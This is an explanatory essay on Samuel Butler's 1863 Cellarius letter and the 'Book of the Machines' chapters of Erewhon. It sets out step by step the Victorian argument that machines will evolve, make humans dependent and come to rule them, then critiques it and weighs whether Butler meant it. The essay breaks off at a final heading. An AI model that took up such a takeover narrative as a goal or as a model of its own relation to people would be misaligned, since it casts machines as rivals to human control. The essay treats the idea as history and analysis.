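# Samuel Butler's argument that machines would evolve to dominate humanity

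## What did Butler claim in his 1863 letter, and where did the idea come from?

In a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) argued that machines were evolving much as plants and animals had, only far faster, and would in time rule over people. He ended by urging readers to destroy every machine immediately. Butler reworked the letter over the next nine years, and its final form fills three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

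### Butler, Darwin and The Press

Butler, a clergyman's son, declined to become a clergyman himself, and after a first-class degree in classics at Cambridge he persuaded his father to pay for his emigration to New Zealand. According to Robinson's entry *Butler, Samuel* in the Dictionary of New Zealand Biography (1990), he sailed on 1 October 1859 and landed in the province of Canterbury on 27 January 1860. By October he had moved his sheep to a run he named Mesopotamia, in the foothills above the Rangitata river. The run grew to some 55,000 acres, and in four years Butler doubled his capital to £8,000. He also spent more and more time in Christchurch, where he wrote for The Press, a newspaper founded in 1861.

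Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out while Butler was at sea, and he read it in the colony. Darwin's theory explains how species change by natural selection. Individuals differ slightly, offspring inherit some of these differences, and those that help them survive and reproduce become more common. Over enough generations, these small changes add up to new species.

Butler first wrote on the subject in a dialogue in The Press of 20 December 1862. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it along with the 1863 letter. One speaker, F., defends Darwin to a reluctant friend, C., using examples from the sheep runs around him. F. says the settlers' cats have multiplied and eaten most of the quail. Once the larks are gone too, famine will kill the weaker and less cunning cats, and the survivors will breed. F. compares this to a farmer improving a flock by culling it, a comparison that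 matters for the later argument about machines.

Somebody sent the dialogue to Darwin, who tried to get it reprinted in England. In his note *To an editor*, dated 24 March and almost certainly from 1863, he offered the piece and praised it for "giving so clear & accurate a view" of his theory. Apparently no journal took it. Darwin did not know who the author was, and that July, in *To Julius von Haast*, he asked the geologist Julius Haast whether he had written the "really excellently done" dialogue.

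The reception in Christchurch was rougher. An unsigned article in January 1863 dismissed Darwin's theory as an old tune on a barrel organ. Butler believed that the Bishop of Wellington had written it, and he replied as "A. M.", posing as a calmer third party who also found fault with the dialogue. On 13 June 1863 the same newspaper printed a letter on machines signed "Cellarius", a Latinised form of "Butler", and the last A. M. letter followed nine days later. Butler was therefore writing about Darwin under two names in the same month, and neither persona can be read simply as Butler speaking for himself.

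### Two forerunners

Parts of the idea were already in print. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces unease about such machines to the industrial towns of the 1840s. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator describes the mills of Manchester, asks why one should deny that a machine lives, and calls it "the mystery of mysteries" to see "machines making machines". Disraeli wrote fifteen years before the *Origin* and had no theory of how such machines might change from one generation to the next.

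The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin, came closer. Reviewing the *Origin* in The Atlantic in July 1860, he compared species to boats. When a boatman fits a new rig or rudder to an old hull, the change corresponds to variation. Old boats wear out or sink, people choose the best sorts for each use, and one primordial boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between die out. Gray recognised that boats do not reproduce, so he made the comparison conditional. "If boats could engender", he wrote, they would pass on their variations as cattle do.

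Gray used boats to make species easier to understand. Butler did the reverse, using species to predict the future of machines. This was much bolder, because a forecast needs the comparison to hold more closely than an illustration does. It is unclear whether Butler knew either passage, and his own account of how *Erewhon* came about mentions neither writer.

### "Darwin among the Machines"

Butler opens the Cellarius letter with the pace of invention. He starts from the simplest machines, which are the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, and proposes that all of them descend from the lever. He compares the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship in the world, and finds that machines have developed enormously while plants and animals have hardly changed in the same time. He asks where this development will lead.

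Butler's argument depends on treating machines as a class of living things. He writes that the vegetable kingdom developed from the mineral and that the animal kingdom followed the vegetable. A third kingdom of life, the mechanical, has now appeared, and the machines of 1863 are only the primitive ancestors of later ones. In his view, a proper study would sort machines into genera and species and trace the links between them. It would also explain how "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection has done for animals and plants. The whole analogy rests on this claim about human use, but Butler gives it only half a sentence because he pleads ignorance and leaves the study to others.

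Butler offers some evidence of descent among machines. Animals have rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from ancestors that needed them, and he finds the same in machines. His example, in a footnote, is the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking the wood. Later pipes kept a smaller knob that no longer served this purpose.

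The watch illustrates a different pattern. Some of the lowest early vertebrates were far larger than their living descendants, and machines too have often shrunk as they improved. The watch descends from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century and is no worse for being small. One day, Butler suggests, everybody may use watches, and clocks will go the way of the extinct saurians. (He says only that this may happen. Clocks have so far survived.)

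Butler then asks which creature will succeed man as master of the earth. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he writes. He says people add daily to the power of machines and supply them with a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". The letter gives no example of this power, though a reader in 1863 might have thought of the governor, the device that holds a steam engine to a steady speed. The claim about self-regulation is the most important step in the letter, because size and strength alone would not make a machine a rival. Butler does not claim that machines will think as people do, and he leaves open how much of intellect self-regulation could replace.

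Butler predicts that humans will become the inferior race, weaker than the machines and worse at self-control, because the machines will feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. Man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and Butler expects the machines to treat him kindly because they will need him to feed, repair and reproduce them. He says that more people every day spend their working lives tending or improving machines, and that machine rule is only a matter of time.

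Butler then changes tone and calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He wants every machine destroyed, without exception, and mankind returned to its primeval condition. This is an early and extreme case of relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology to avoid a danger. Butler expects the objection that this is impossible as human affairs now stand, and he treats it as evidence for his argument. If people cannot destroy the machines, he says, then "the mischief is already done" and human servitude has begun.

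Butler concludes too quickly that we serve machines because we cannot give them up. Being unable to do without something shows dependence on it, but a farmer who would starve without wheat is not ruled by it. Butler also says, a few paragraphs earlier, that if mankind died out, the machines would suffer at least as badly as the people of Britain would if they lost all their animals and all foreign trade. By his own test, that dependence would make the machines our slaves. The impossibility of going back is good evidence for a weaker claim, that a society can lose the power to reverse a choice before anyone has noticed making it.

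### Is it natural selection?

The larger problem is the half-sentence about "subservience to the use of man". Butler had explained natural selection accurately six months earlier, using cats and sheep as examples, so it is fair to judge his example of the watch by the same standard.

| | Cats gone wild | A farmer's flock | Watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Kittens, by chance | Lambs, by chance | Designs, mostly on purpose |
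| What is inherited? | Bodily traits, through birth | Bodily traits, through birth | Patterns, tools and skills, through makers |
| Who or what selects? | Famine and enemies | The farmer | Makers and buyers |

People select watches much as they select livestock. Watches grew smaller because people wanted smaller watches, and if clocks ever die out it will be because people stop buying them. Butler knew this, and his own term, "human selection", describes what a breeder does. In the footnote on the pipe, he explains that useless parts are rarer in machines than in animals because of "the more prompt action of the human selection", which he contrasts with the slower and surer action of natural selection.

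Even selective breeding is only loosely like watchmaking. A sheep farmer has to wait for a ewe to bear a lamb with better wool, whereas a watchmaker who wants a thinner movement can design one. He can also borrow a spring or an escapement from a different kind of device, while a breeder cannot give sheep a useful feature of the goat. Watches also don't pass anything on to other watches. If a file slips and one wheel comes out slightly better than intended, later watches will have the improvement only if a person notices and copies it. Gray's condition has not been met, because it is the design that descends with changes, and it does so through people's thought and work.

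This distinction also matters for Butler's conclusion. Wild animals evolve traits that help them survive, often at the expense of others. Breeders keep the traits that serve their own purposes, and centuries of selection have made sheep woollier without making them any more likely to dominate people. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, one would expect machines to become better servants. To conclude that they will become masters, Butler needs another premise, either that the most useful machines are also the ones their owners can least do without, or that people will at some point lose control over which machines are selected. He hints at the first when he describes people bound to the service of machines, but does not argue for it.

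The history of machines still resembles evolution in that deliberate choices by many people can add up to a result that nobody chose. Clocks could become extinct because people buy watches, though no buyer chooses that outcome. The knob on the pipe is a small example, since makers kept copying it after it had lost its use, and presumably none of them could have said why.

### From the letter to *Erewhon*

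In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled a second article on machines, printed in The Press "shortly after the first", of which he had no copy. In December 1960 a reader named Primrose cited this in a letter, *Butler and Mesopotamia*, and asked the newspaper to search its files. The editor replied that the issue of 15 September 1863 contained a letter headed "From Our Mad Correspondent", and that Professor Joseph Jones, in a new book on Butler's New Zealand years, thought it very likely that Butler had written it.

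Older evidence strengthens the attribution to Butler. On 7 December 1863, Emma Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker on her husband's behalf and enclosed two "squibs" by the author of the dialogue, whom she named as a Mr Butler. The editors of Darwin's correspondence identify them as the pieces of 13 June and 15 September. Darwin kept both, and the Cambridge University Library catalogue lists the second, *Letter to the editor*, under the signature "Lunaticus".

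This may not be the article Butler had in mind. He remembered one that treated machines "from a different point of view" and led to his later theory of evolution. That description fits "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's work"), which he sent from England after leaving New Zealand in June 1864. The Press printed it on 29 July 1865. In it he rejects the view of "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, and treats machines as extra limbs of the human body. He was writing more than thirty years later, and probably remembered the content correctly but got the date wrong.

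That same month he was promoting the opposite view in London, where a paper called the Reasoner published "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the Cellarius letter, on 1 July 1865. For the next five years Butler studied painting and wrote hardly anything. In the autumn of 1870 a friend suggested that he string his old articles together into a book, and he worked on it on Sundays. The publishers Chapman & Hall rejected the manuscript, but Trübner published it as *Erewhon* in the last days of March 1872, and the first edition sold out in about three weeks.

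Chapters 23 to 25 of *Erewhon*, the "Book of the Machines", repeat parts of the 1863 letter almost word for word. In the passage about watches, Butler still suggests that clocks may die out, but now compares them to ichthyosaurs. He also clarified a point that the letter had left vague. The treatise's writer fears "none of the existing machines", but he does fear how fast they are turning into something else.

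## How does the Book of the Machines argue that servants become masters?

The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range and finds a country whose people had destroyed their more complicated machines about five hundred years earlier. An antiquary gives him a copy of the treatise that persuaded them to do it, and he translates as much of it as he can follow.

"The Book of the Machines," whose author Butler leaves unnamed, makes much the same forecast as Cellarius's letter, but it argues in more stages and answers objections that the letter skipped or dealt with in a phrase.

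### The steps of the argument

1. Consciousness once arose where there had been none. An observer who saw the earth as a hot, slowly cooling ball, and who knew no physical science, would have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it.
2. Consciousness may therefore arise again in some new kind of body, and the new kind of mind may differ from an animal's as much as an animal's differs from a plant's.
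3. Machines are the likeliest place for it, because they have changed more in a thousand years than living things have in millions. The author supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and asks what machines will become if the world lasts twenty million more.
4. The danger lies in this rate of change and not in any existing machine.
5. People already depend on machines, and anyone who stops improving them loses to competitors.
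6. Dependence turns by degrees into subjection, so people should halt mechanical progress while they still can.

The story of the cooling earth shows only that a new kind of mind is possible. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that the story is scientific heresy because it has nature working differently at different times. That seems unfair, since the imaginary observer goes wrong because he knows no science, and the laws of nature need not change for him to be surprised. The story's real weakness is that someone who was wrong about one supposed impossibility may be right about the next, so it doesn't show how likely machine minds are.

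"The Book of the Machines" also answers the objection that machines act only "mechanically". Some plants close their petals on a fly but ignore a drop of rain or a bit of stick, though they have no brain. If this behaviour involves a little consciousness, the behaviour of an advanced engine may too. If it doesn't, and if evolution is true, then human beings descend from ancestors that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machine consciousness is impossible in principle. It does require machines to have descendants, which the treatise acknowledges, and several later pages discuss how machines reproduce.

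He finds signs of the change in feeding and communication, where machines take over what people or animals used to do for them. A spade or a plough runs on food that a man or a horse has eaten, whereas the vapour-engine burns its own coal and so, in his terms, has a stomach. One train already warns another with its whistle, though only because the driver hears it, and he expects that machines will one day hear for themselves. He doubts that human moral influence would keep such machines in check, and he would put little trust in any moral sense they had.

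### "Machines only serve us"

The Book of the Machines fairly states the objection most readers will want to raise, that machines are servants. On this view, a vapour-engine is just a more economical kind of horse, people scrap any machine that stops being useful, and machines owe all their progress to human wants, so they must always be man's inferiors. The letter's comparison with livestock had raised the same difficulty, but the letter did not address it.

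The author accepts the facts but denies that they settle who is master, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He asks the reader to imagine that all machines and machine-made food vanished at once, along with all knowledge of how to make more. Mankind would die out in six weeks, he says, except for a few survivors who would soon be worse off than monkeys. But he counts knives, levers and clothes as machines, and needing a coat no more makes someone a servant than needing wheat does.

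Butler's remarks on steam are more persuasive. Steam power has allowed the population to grow too large to live without it, so giving it up would not bring back the life people led before. It would be as if the population had suddenly doubled with no extra food. Here Butler explains how a choice becomes hard to reverse, which the letter had only asserted.

The author argues that people who use machines wherever it is profitable do best, while those who neglect them or use inferior ones fall behind and may even die. He calls this the art of the machines, which "serve that they may rule". Animals improve by struggling with one another, and he argues that machines, which cannot struggle, have got people to do it for them. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe this as people and machines evolving together, driven by market economics. The author also points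 to the stokers, colliers, pitmen and coal merchants who already spend their lives supplying engines, and suspects that more people now tend machinery than tend other people.

### "Machines cannot reproduce"

The Book of the Machines argues that machines have a reproductive system, which they would need to evolve in the ordinary way. Nobody has seen two vapour-engines produce a young one, but the book defines a reproductive system as a system for reproduction, and machines make nearly all other machines. People have to set them to work, but red clover also cannot reproduce unless the humble bee (now usually called the bumblebee) carries its pollen, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The book counts the bee as part of the clover's system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

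A second difficulty is that machines do not produce their own kind. Machinery makes thimbles, for example, but a thimble cannot make another. The author points out that a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, since it lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis, and that most ants and bees never breed at all. He thinks a complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single thing. Each part of a vapour-engine has its own "special breeders", machines that make only that part, and another department of the system puts the parts together. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as an idea of collective reproduction, in which a varied group of machines makes more machines although none can copy itself alone.

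The clover shows that a living thing may need outside help to reproduce, but the bee's help is limited. A clover seed already contains what it needs to grow into clover, whereas an engineer designs the engine and can change the design completely before the next one. People therefore do the work of the seed as well as that of the bee. The author concedes that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system" so far, and his case depends on what he thinks will develop from it.

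### "Machines have no will"

The Book of the Machines answers the objection that an engine on the rails with its steam up cannot help going, while its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. It replies that the driver only pleases to stop where other people have told him to, or where something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they give him food and warmth, and he will stop driving if they don't, much as the engine will stop without fuel.

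This rests on a general argument for determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event. What a man does depends on his constitution and the forces acting on him. If two identical cowards met identical terrors, the author says, they would run away in the same way, even a thousand years apart. People believe in free choice because they cannot see all the causes. Atmore compares this argument to that of the French physicist Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. Atmore also points out a contradiction, because elsewhere in the treatise engines refuse to work when people break their terms, as though they could choose.

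Even if determinism is true, it supports the argument less than the author supposes. The actions of the driver and the engine both have causes, but so does the fall of a dead leaf that the wind shakes from a tree, which is the author's own comparison. The driver differs from the leaf because he has wants and changes his behaviour to meet them. The author grants that the driver is conscious of his wants and that the engine does not seem to be. He calls this difference temporary, but that is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

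Butler's earlier letter mentioned "self-regulating" power without giving an example. The treatise gives several from the vapour-engine, including the governor and the way the engine supplies itself with oil. It compares machines with an oyster, which can cope with only as many emergencies as it is likely to meet. Machines can cope with few so far, but the treatise argues that the number rises because people keep the improvements that guard against breakdown. This is the best evidence in the treatise, since it concerns what machines can do and doesn't depend on free will or consciousness. But a governor holds the engine to a speed that a person has chosen. Better self-regulation can reduce the attention a machine needs without giving it any aim of its own.

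### "We shall be well kept"

In the 1863 letter, Butler wrote as Cellarius that man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication" under the machines than in his present wild state. The novel repeats much of the passage but attributes it to the many people who "seem inclined to acquiesce" in subjection. Like Cellarius, they expect machines to treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. They add that the change will come so gradually that nobody's pride will suffer, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price.

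The claim was a rather consoling forecast in the letter, but the change of speaker in the novel makes it part of the explanation for why people will not resist.

"The Book of the Machines" doesn't dispute that life under the machines would be comfortable. Its writer replies that he has nothing in common with people who argue from comfort, and he recoils from the idea of any successor to mankind. This is a judgement about what matters, and it will not persuade a reader who cares only about comfort.

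He could have given a better answer, because his opponents promise happiness only "so long as" man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". If machines come to feed and reproduce themselves, as the author has just argued they may, that condition fails. The letter has the same problem, because Cellarius says that the breeding of machines will always stay in human hands, but a few sentences later allows that they may develop reproductive organs. Horses are also a discouraging precedent if the vapour-engine is a more economical kind of horse, since it could replace them.

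### From dependence to domination

None of these replies quite shows that dependence leads to domination. A supplier gains power over people who depend on him if he can withhold what they need and has a reason to. A coal merchant, for example, can refuse to deliver until customers pay more. The Book of the Machines describes engines as if they could bargain too, since they "only serve on condition of being served" and otherwise break down or refuse to work. But an engine without water stops whether or not stopping benefits it. Atmore reads the passage as satire and thinks irritation would be a more fitting response than fear.

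Competition may explain more, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Two manufacturers, Ash and Birch, each sell 24,000 yards of cotton cloth a week at 10 pence a yard, and for simplicity their sales volumes never change. The cloth costs 9 pence a yard to make, so each man earns 24,000 pence a week, or £100 at the old rate of 240 pence to the pound. A new loom would cut the cost to 6 pence. Ash distrusts it and refuses to buy. Birch installs it and drops his price to 8 pence, and Ash has to match him to keep his customers. If Ash buys the loom too, competition brings the price down to 7 pence.

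| | Price per yard | Ash's weekly result | Birch's weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the new loom | 10 pence | £100 profit | £100 profit |
| Only Birch has it | 8 pence | £100 loss | £200 profit |
| Both have it | 7 pence | £100 profit | £100 profit |

With savings of £1,000, Ash can hold out for ten weeks before he must buy the loom or close. Once both men have it, they earn exactly what they earned at the start, and the author is right that neither can go back alone. Ash could refuse safely only if Birch agreed to refuse too, or if a law bound them both, and the public would then go on paying 10 pence for cloth that could cost 7.

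The example does not show that looms have interests or rule anybody. If the saving had come from a cheaper dye, every figure in the table would be the same, and nobody would say that the dye had become master of the cotton trade. Ash gives way to Birch and to the people who buy cloth. The Book of the Machines partly admits this when it says that people do the machines' struggling for them, but it still credits the machines with the result.

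### 271 years of inventions

Cellarius had wanted every machine destroyed. The Book of the Machines cannot propose this, since by its own estimate nearly everyone would die within six weeks. It calls for an end to mechanical progress and the destruction of the improvements made in the last three hundred years. It presents three hundred years as a compromise, with five hundred as the preferred figure, and trusts people to manage the machines that remain.

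The Erewhonians settled on a cutoff of 271 years, after a long dispute over whether to spare a type of washerwoman's mangle. They wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. A reaction led to a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that lasted many years and reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, but to do so they had to contribute to the mechanical progress they opposed, using every known improvement in weaponry and inventing several new weapons. They were in Ash's position, except that they faced an enemy instead of a competitor. Their victory removed that enemy, and by the time of the narrator's visit only antiquaries took any interest in the old machines.

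### Machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tried to answer the treatise. He argued that machines are extra limbs rather than a separate race, and that man is a "machinate mammal", an animal that keeps some of its limbs outside its body. When a man digs, the spade lengthens his forearm and its blade becomes a new kind of hand. He called a train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once.

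Butler took this view, and some of its wording, from his 1865 article "Lucubratio Ebria". There he imagines an ape that learns to carry a stick, begins to walk upright with its help, and then finds that the stick also works as a lever. He argues that the mind grew as the body gained new powers, so people are now "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". The bee also has a high civilisation, but she is "poorly off for hands", adds no limbs to her own, and hardly changes from one century to the next.

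If machines are limbs, the question of who will rule does not arise, since nobody is the slave of his own arm. Atmore therefore reads the reply as a charge that the whole attack rests on the mistake of treating people and machines as separate things. How convincing this is depends on the machine. A spade makes a good limb because it stops when the digger stops, but a vapour-engine with a governor keeps its speed while the driver looks elsewhere, and each such improvement makes it less like an arm. The limb theory also doesn't solve Ash's problem, since he still cannot give up the new loom on his own.

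The defender of machines himself fears that they will weaken the human body, a concern that does not appear in "Lucubratio Ebria". Machines make people more equal in strength and so soften competition, which he worries will let people of weaker physique survive and pass their weakness on. The body might eventually become a rudimentary organ, as useless as the knob on the tobacco pipe. Taylor and Dorin present this as Butler's own concern, though in the novel it belongs to the machines' defender.

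The defender also observes that some people have many more limbs than others. A rich man can hire a special train and send a message across the country in a second, while a poor man has only his legs and may wait weeks for the same news. The defender therefore classifies people by their horse-power and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs. In "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler had called the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen", and had said that rich and poor now differ more in physical organisation than the races of mankind. He added that having a thousand horse-power makes a man more highly organised but not better. On this view, a stoker who spends his life feeding an engine works for its owner, whereas the Book of the Machines counts men like him among the machines' slaves.

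## Did Butler mean it?

In July 1865 Butler described machines first as our rivals and then, four weeks later, as our limbs. *Erewhon* contains both views, so a reader needs further evidence to take either as Butler's opinion.

People have read the machine chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense, as a satire on arguing from analogy, as a serious inquiry into whether living things are mechanisms, and as a sincere warning. Butler commented on his intentions several times over nearly forty years, and his comments are not all consistent.

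### What Butler told Darwin

The best evidence that Butler was joking about Darwin is the text itself, in which he finds species, rudimentary organs and missing links among household objects. A sceptic might say that Darwin's reasoning can't be worth much if it works equally well on tobacco pipes. Several reviewers of *Erewhon* read the machine chapters this way.

On 11 May 1872, about six weeks after *Erewhon* came out, Butler wrote to Darwin about the novel. In the letter, published as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the idea that machines will supplant mankind an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and then put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. He said he had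 kept quiet about this partly because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled both the plausibility and the joke.

Darwin's reply is lost, but in it he told Butler that he had sent for the novel, and on 19 May Butler visited the Darwins. In *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, Butler thanked them for the visit and for the two guineas Darwin had paid a young friend of Butler's for drawings of dogs, which Darwin used in his book on the expression of the emotions. Some later accounts say that Butler's ideas about machines offended Darwin, but Butler's letters from that May suggest otherwise. One such account is Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, which relies on a 1997 book for the claim.

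Butler made the denial public in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872. He wrote that few things would be "more distasteful" to him than to laugh at Darwin. He was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" seemed most naturally aimed. He refused to name the book in the preface, and only the letter identifies it as the *Analogy*.

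Butler had an obvious motive for saying all this in 1872, since he admired Darwin and wanted his good opinion. But he had said much the same earlier, when he had no critics to placate. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, quotes Butler's 1865 London article "The Mechanical Creation", where he writes that ridiculing Darwin's great work is "the last thing which we should wish to do". That article and his 1862 dialogue defending Darwin make it very unlikely that Butler set out to mock him.

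The chapters may still have made Darwin's theory look weaker. Kerrigan quotes Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard, who edited *Erewhon* in 1981 and thought that Butler "at least seemed to show" that the theory was more metaphor than explanation. Atmore finds the novel less critical of Darwin than people suppose, though he thinks one of its targets is Darwin's habit of conflating natural selection with selection by breeders.

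### Joseph Butler's *Analogy*

Joseph Butler was answering the deists, who believed that God had made the world but rejected the Bible as his revelation. They objected that scripture was inconsistent and often unjust. Butler replied that nature contains difficulties of the same kind. Since deists accepted God as the author of nature despite those difficulties, they could not use similar ones to prove that God was not the author of scripture. Darwin had quoted from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*, according to the editors' notes to Samuel Butler's letter.

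Samuel Butler does not say in his letter which parts of the *Analogy* he was parodying, but the book's opening chapter is a good candidate. In it, Joseph Butler argues for life after death by pointing to the changes that living things already go through. A person was once an infant in the womb, and a worm turns into a fly. He concludes that a future state as different from this life as this life is from the womb would fit with the rest of nature.

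The Book of the Machines uses the same pattern to argue that a new kind of mind may arise. Both writers point to great changes in the past, present a further one as ordinary, and leave the opponent to show why it should not happen.

Several comic details fit a parody of this kind. In the treatise, a potato in a dark cellar shows "low cunning" by growing towards the light. The antiquary who supplies the treatise in the novel examines the narrator's tobacco pipe and is delighted to conclude that the knob under the bowl must be rudimentary. When Butler first used the pipe example, in 1863, he presented it as an answer to "a learned brother philosopher" who had seen his manuscript.

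In the best of these jokes, the narrator of *Erewhon* opens chapter 25 by apologizing for omitting a "very long and untranslatable digression" on the families of machines. He says it sorted machines into genera, species and varieties, found links between machines that seemed to have little in common, and showed that many other links had perished. This is the evidence that a theory of mechanical descent most needs. Butler had also promised it and excused himself from supplying it in 1863, when, writing as Cellarius, he left the work to others.

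Another theologian, William Paley, may be a target. His *Natural Theology* (1802) argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a maker from the way its parts serve a purpose, and that the parts of animals are evidence of a maker too. Early in *Erewhon*, a magistrate looks horrified when he sees the narrator's watch. The narrator at first thinks the man takes the watch for the designer of himself and the universe, and feels "a little piqued with Paley" for misleading him.

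Breuer (1975), in *Samuel Butler's "The Book of the Machines" and the Argument from Design*, connects the machine chapters with Paley's argument. The connection makes sense, because Paley likened animals to machines to prove that animals had a designer, and the treatise reverses the comparison to suggest that machines will evolve. Kerrigan cautions that Butler never named Paley as a target of these chapters.

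Kerrigan also doubts that the method of analogy was Butler's main target. He points out that the treatise and the reply to it both argue by analogy, so he thinks Butler must have been mocking the wild conclusions of professional men who hide behind rhetoric. But the shared method seems to be evidence that analogy was the target. A satirist could show very well that the method is unreliable by using it to prove both that machines are our rivals and that they are our own limbs.

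Butler's next book was a similar performance, and he clearly enjoyed making a bad argument persuasive. *The Fair Haven* (1873) is presented as a defence of the Resurrection by a pious author whom Butler invented. This author concedes so much to unbelievers that he damages his own case. *The Rock*, a conservative church paper, praised the book over two issues.

### From machines to *Life and Habit*

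In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), which Kerrigan quotes at length, Butler gave a more serious account of how he came to write about machines. Darwin's book had left him wondering where the first living things came from, and he asked himself whether life might be just a very intricate mechanism.

Butler imagined a clockwork mouse good enough to fool a cat, and then a better one that could run, stop, start again without further winding, and seem to eat and clean its face. People too might at first believe it was alive. If human beings were only more complicated mechanisms of this sort, machines might one day become complicated enough to count as living. He called this a hypothesis and based the 1863 letter on it.

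Butler soon left the argument that machines would evolve to dominate humanity for one he "believed more", that machines are limbs. After *The Fair Haven* he reversed this view and considered limbs as machines, which raised the question of how people make their own limbs without knowing how.

Butler answered it in *Life and Habit* (1877), where he argued that heredity is a form of memory. In his view, an embryo builds its body as a practised craftsman makes a tool, by a habit so old that it has become unconscious. It has this habit because it is in some sense the same person as its ancestors, so offspring can inherit what their parents learned. Butler still believed the theory "to be quite sound" in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, but genetics has since explained heredity without such memory.

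The theory also led to his break with Darwin. Kerrigan says that Butler fully understood natural selection only while he was finishing *Life and Habit*, which is hard to reconcile with the accurate account in the 1862 dialogue. Perhaps he realised only in 1877 how little room natural selection left for purpose, which his own theory placed at the centre of evolution. He quickly added chapters attacking natural selection.

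Two years later he published *Evolution, Old and New*, which championed earlier evolutionists, including Darwin's grandfather Erasmus. Darwin was then preparing an English edition of a German essay on Erasmus. Its translator, Dallas, asked Darwin in *Letter no. 12045* whether Butler's book did not "rather take the wind out of our sails". In *Unconscious Memory* Butler accused Darwin of deliberately giving the impression that nobody before him had done important work on evolution. None of this is evidence that Butler was mocking Darwin in 1872, when Butler still admired him.

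The accounts Butler gave in 1872 and 1880 each suited the occasion. In 1872 he needed to reassure Darwin that the machines were only a joke, and in 1880 he wanted to show that his theory of heredity had grown out of long thought. Both accounts can be largely true, since people often take up an idea for fun and then find a real question in it. Even in 1880 he said there was "plenty of amusement" in the first view.

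The comedy in *Erewhon* proves little about whether Butler meant the argument. The cunning potato in the 1872 edition looks like a joke about people who find minds everywhere, yet five years later Butler argued in earnest that an embryo knows how to build its own body. When he enlarged the book in 1901, he gave an outline of this theory to an Erewhonian philosopher who defends the rights of vegetables. He was therefore quite capable of giving an opinion he held to a ridiculous character.

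However, Butler did not come to believe that machines would take over. His later view grew out of the limb theory and treated living things as more purposeful than Darwin's theory did. In *Victorians and the Machine*, Sussman (1968) follows the early sketches into the machine chapters. According to Kerrigan, he does this to explore Butler's growing vitalism, the belief that something more than mechanism drives living things. The sketches may have begun as an inquiry into whether life is mechanism, and Butler eventually concluded that it is not.

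### Was it a warning?

The passages about stokers, colliers and a population that cannot live without steam describe real features of Victorian life, and nothing in them sounds like a joke. The web page *darwin among the machines* reports that Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, thought readers should discount only the 1863 letter's final call to destroy the machines. On this view, Butler meant what he said about machinery domesticating people.

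Butler's behavior suggests that he was not greatly alarmed by machines. In December 1863, six months after demanding, as Cellarius, that every machine be destroyed, he rode on the first locomotive to run in New Zealand. Kerrigan, who records the trip, finds nothing in Butler's other work to suggest that he feared technology.

Butler's remedy also kept changing. "The Mechanical Creation" (1865) still has machines overtaking people, but it drops the apocalyptic ending and predicts that the machines will go on serving human interests. In *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians spend several years arguing over a washerwoman's mangle before ruling it dangerous. Butler may have changed his mind between versions, but the dispute over the mangle is hard to reconcile with an urgent warning.

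The strongest evidence that Butler's warning was not sincere comes at the climax of the treatise. Its author says that the thought of humanity being surpassed horrifies him as much as believing that his ancestors were ever "other than human beings" would. He would "lose all self-respect" if even one of them had been another kind of creature a million years ago.

But his case against the machines depends on evolution. If species evolve, he had non-human ancestors and has already lost his self-respect. If they don't, he has lost his main reason for expecting machines to develop as living things have. Butler had defended Darwin in print, so he can hardly have missed this problem.

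Despite the contradiction, a person can accept having apes for ancestors and still object to being replaced by machines, because the replacement would harm people alive at the time. But the contradiction does show that Butler gave the author a bad reason just where the author calls for action, which would be strange if Butler believed in the cause.

Butler almost certainly did not mean the call to destroy machines, and he told Darwin plainly that he thought the forecast absurd. He may still have meant some of what he wrote about human dependence on machines, since an absurd argument can contain a true observation. He could also have been satirical at some stages of his work and serious at others. He seems to have started with a game in 1863, taken the limb theory more seriously by 1865, used both views for satire in 1872, and built a theory of heredity on one of them in 1877.

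### The satirist as a witness

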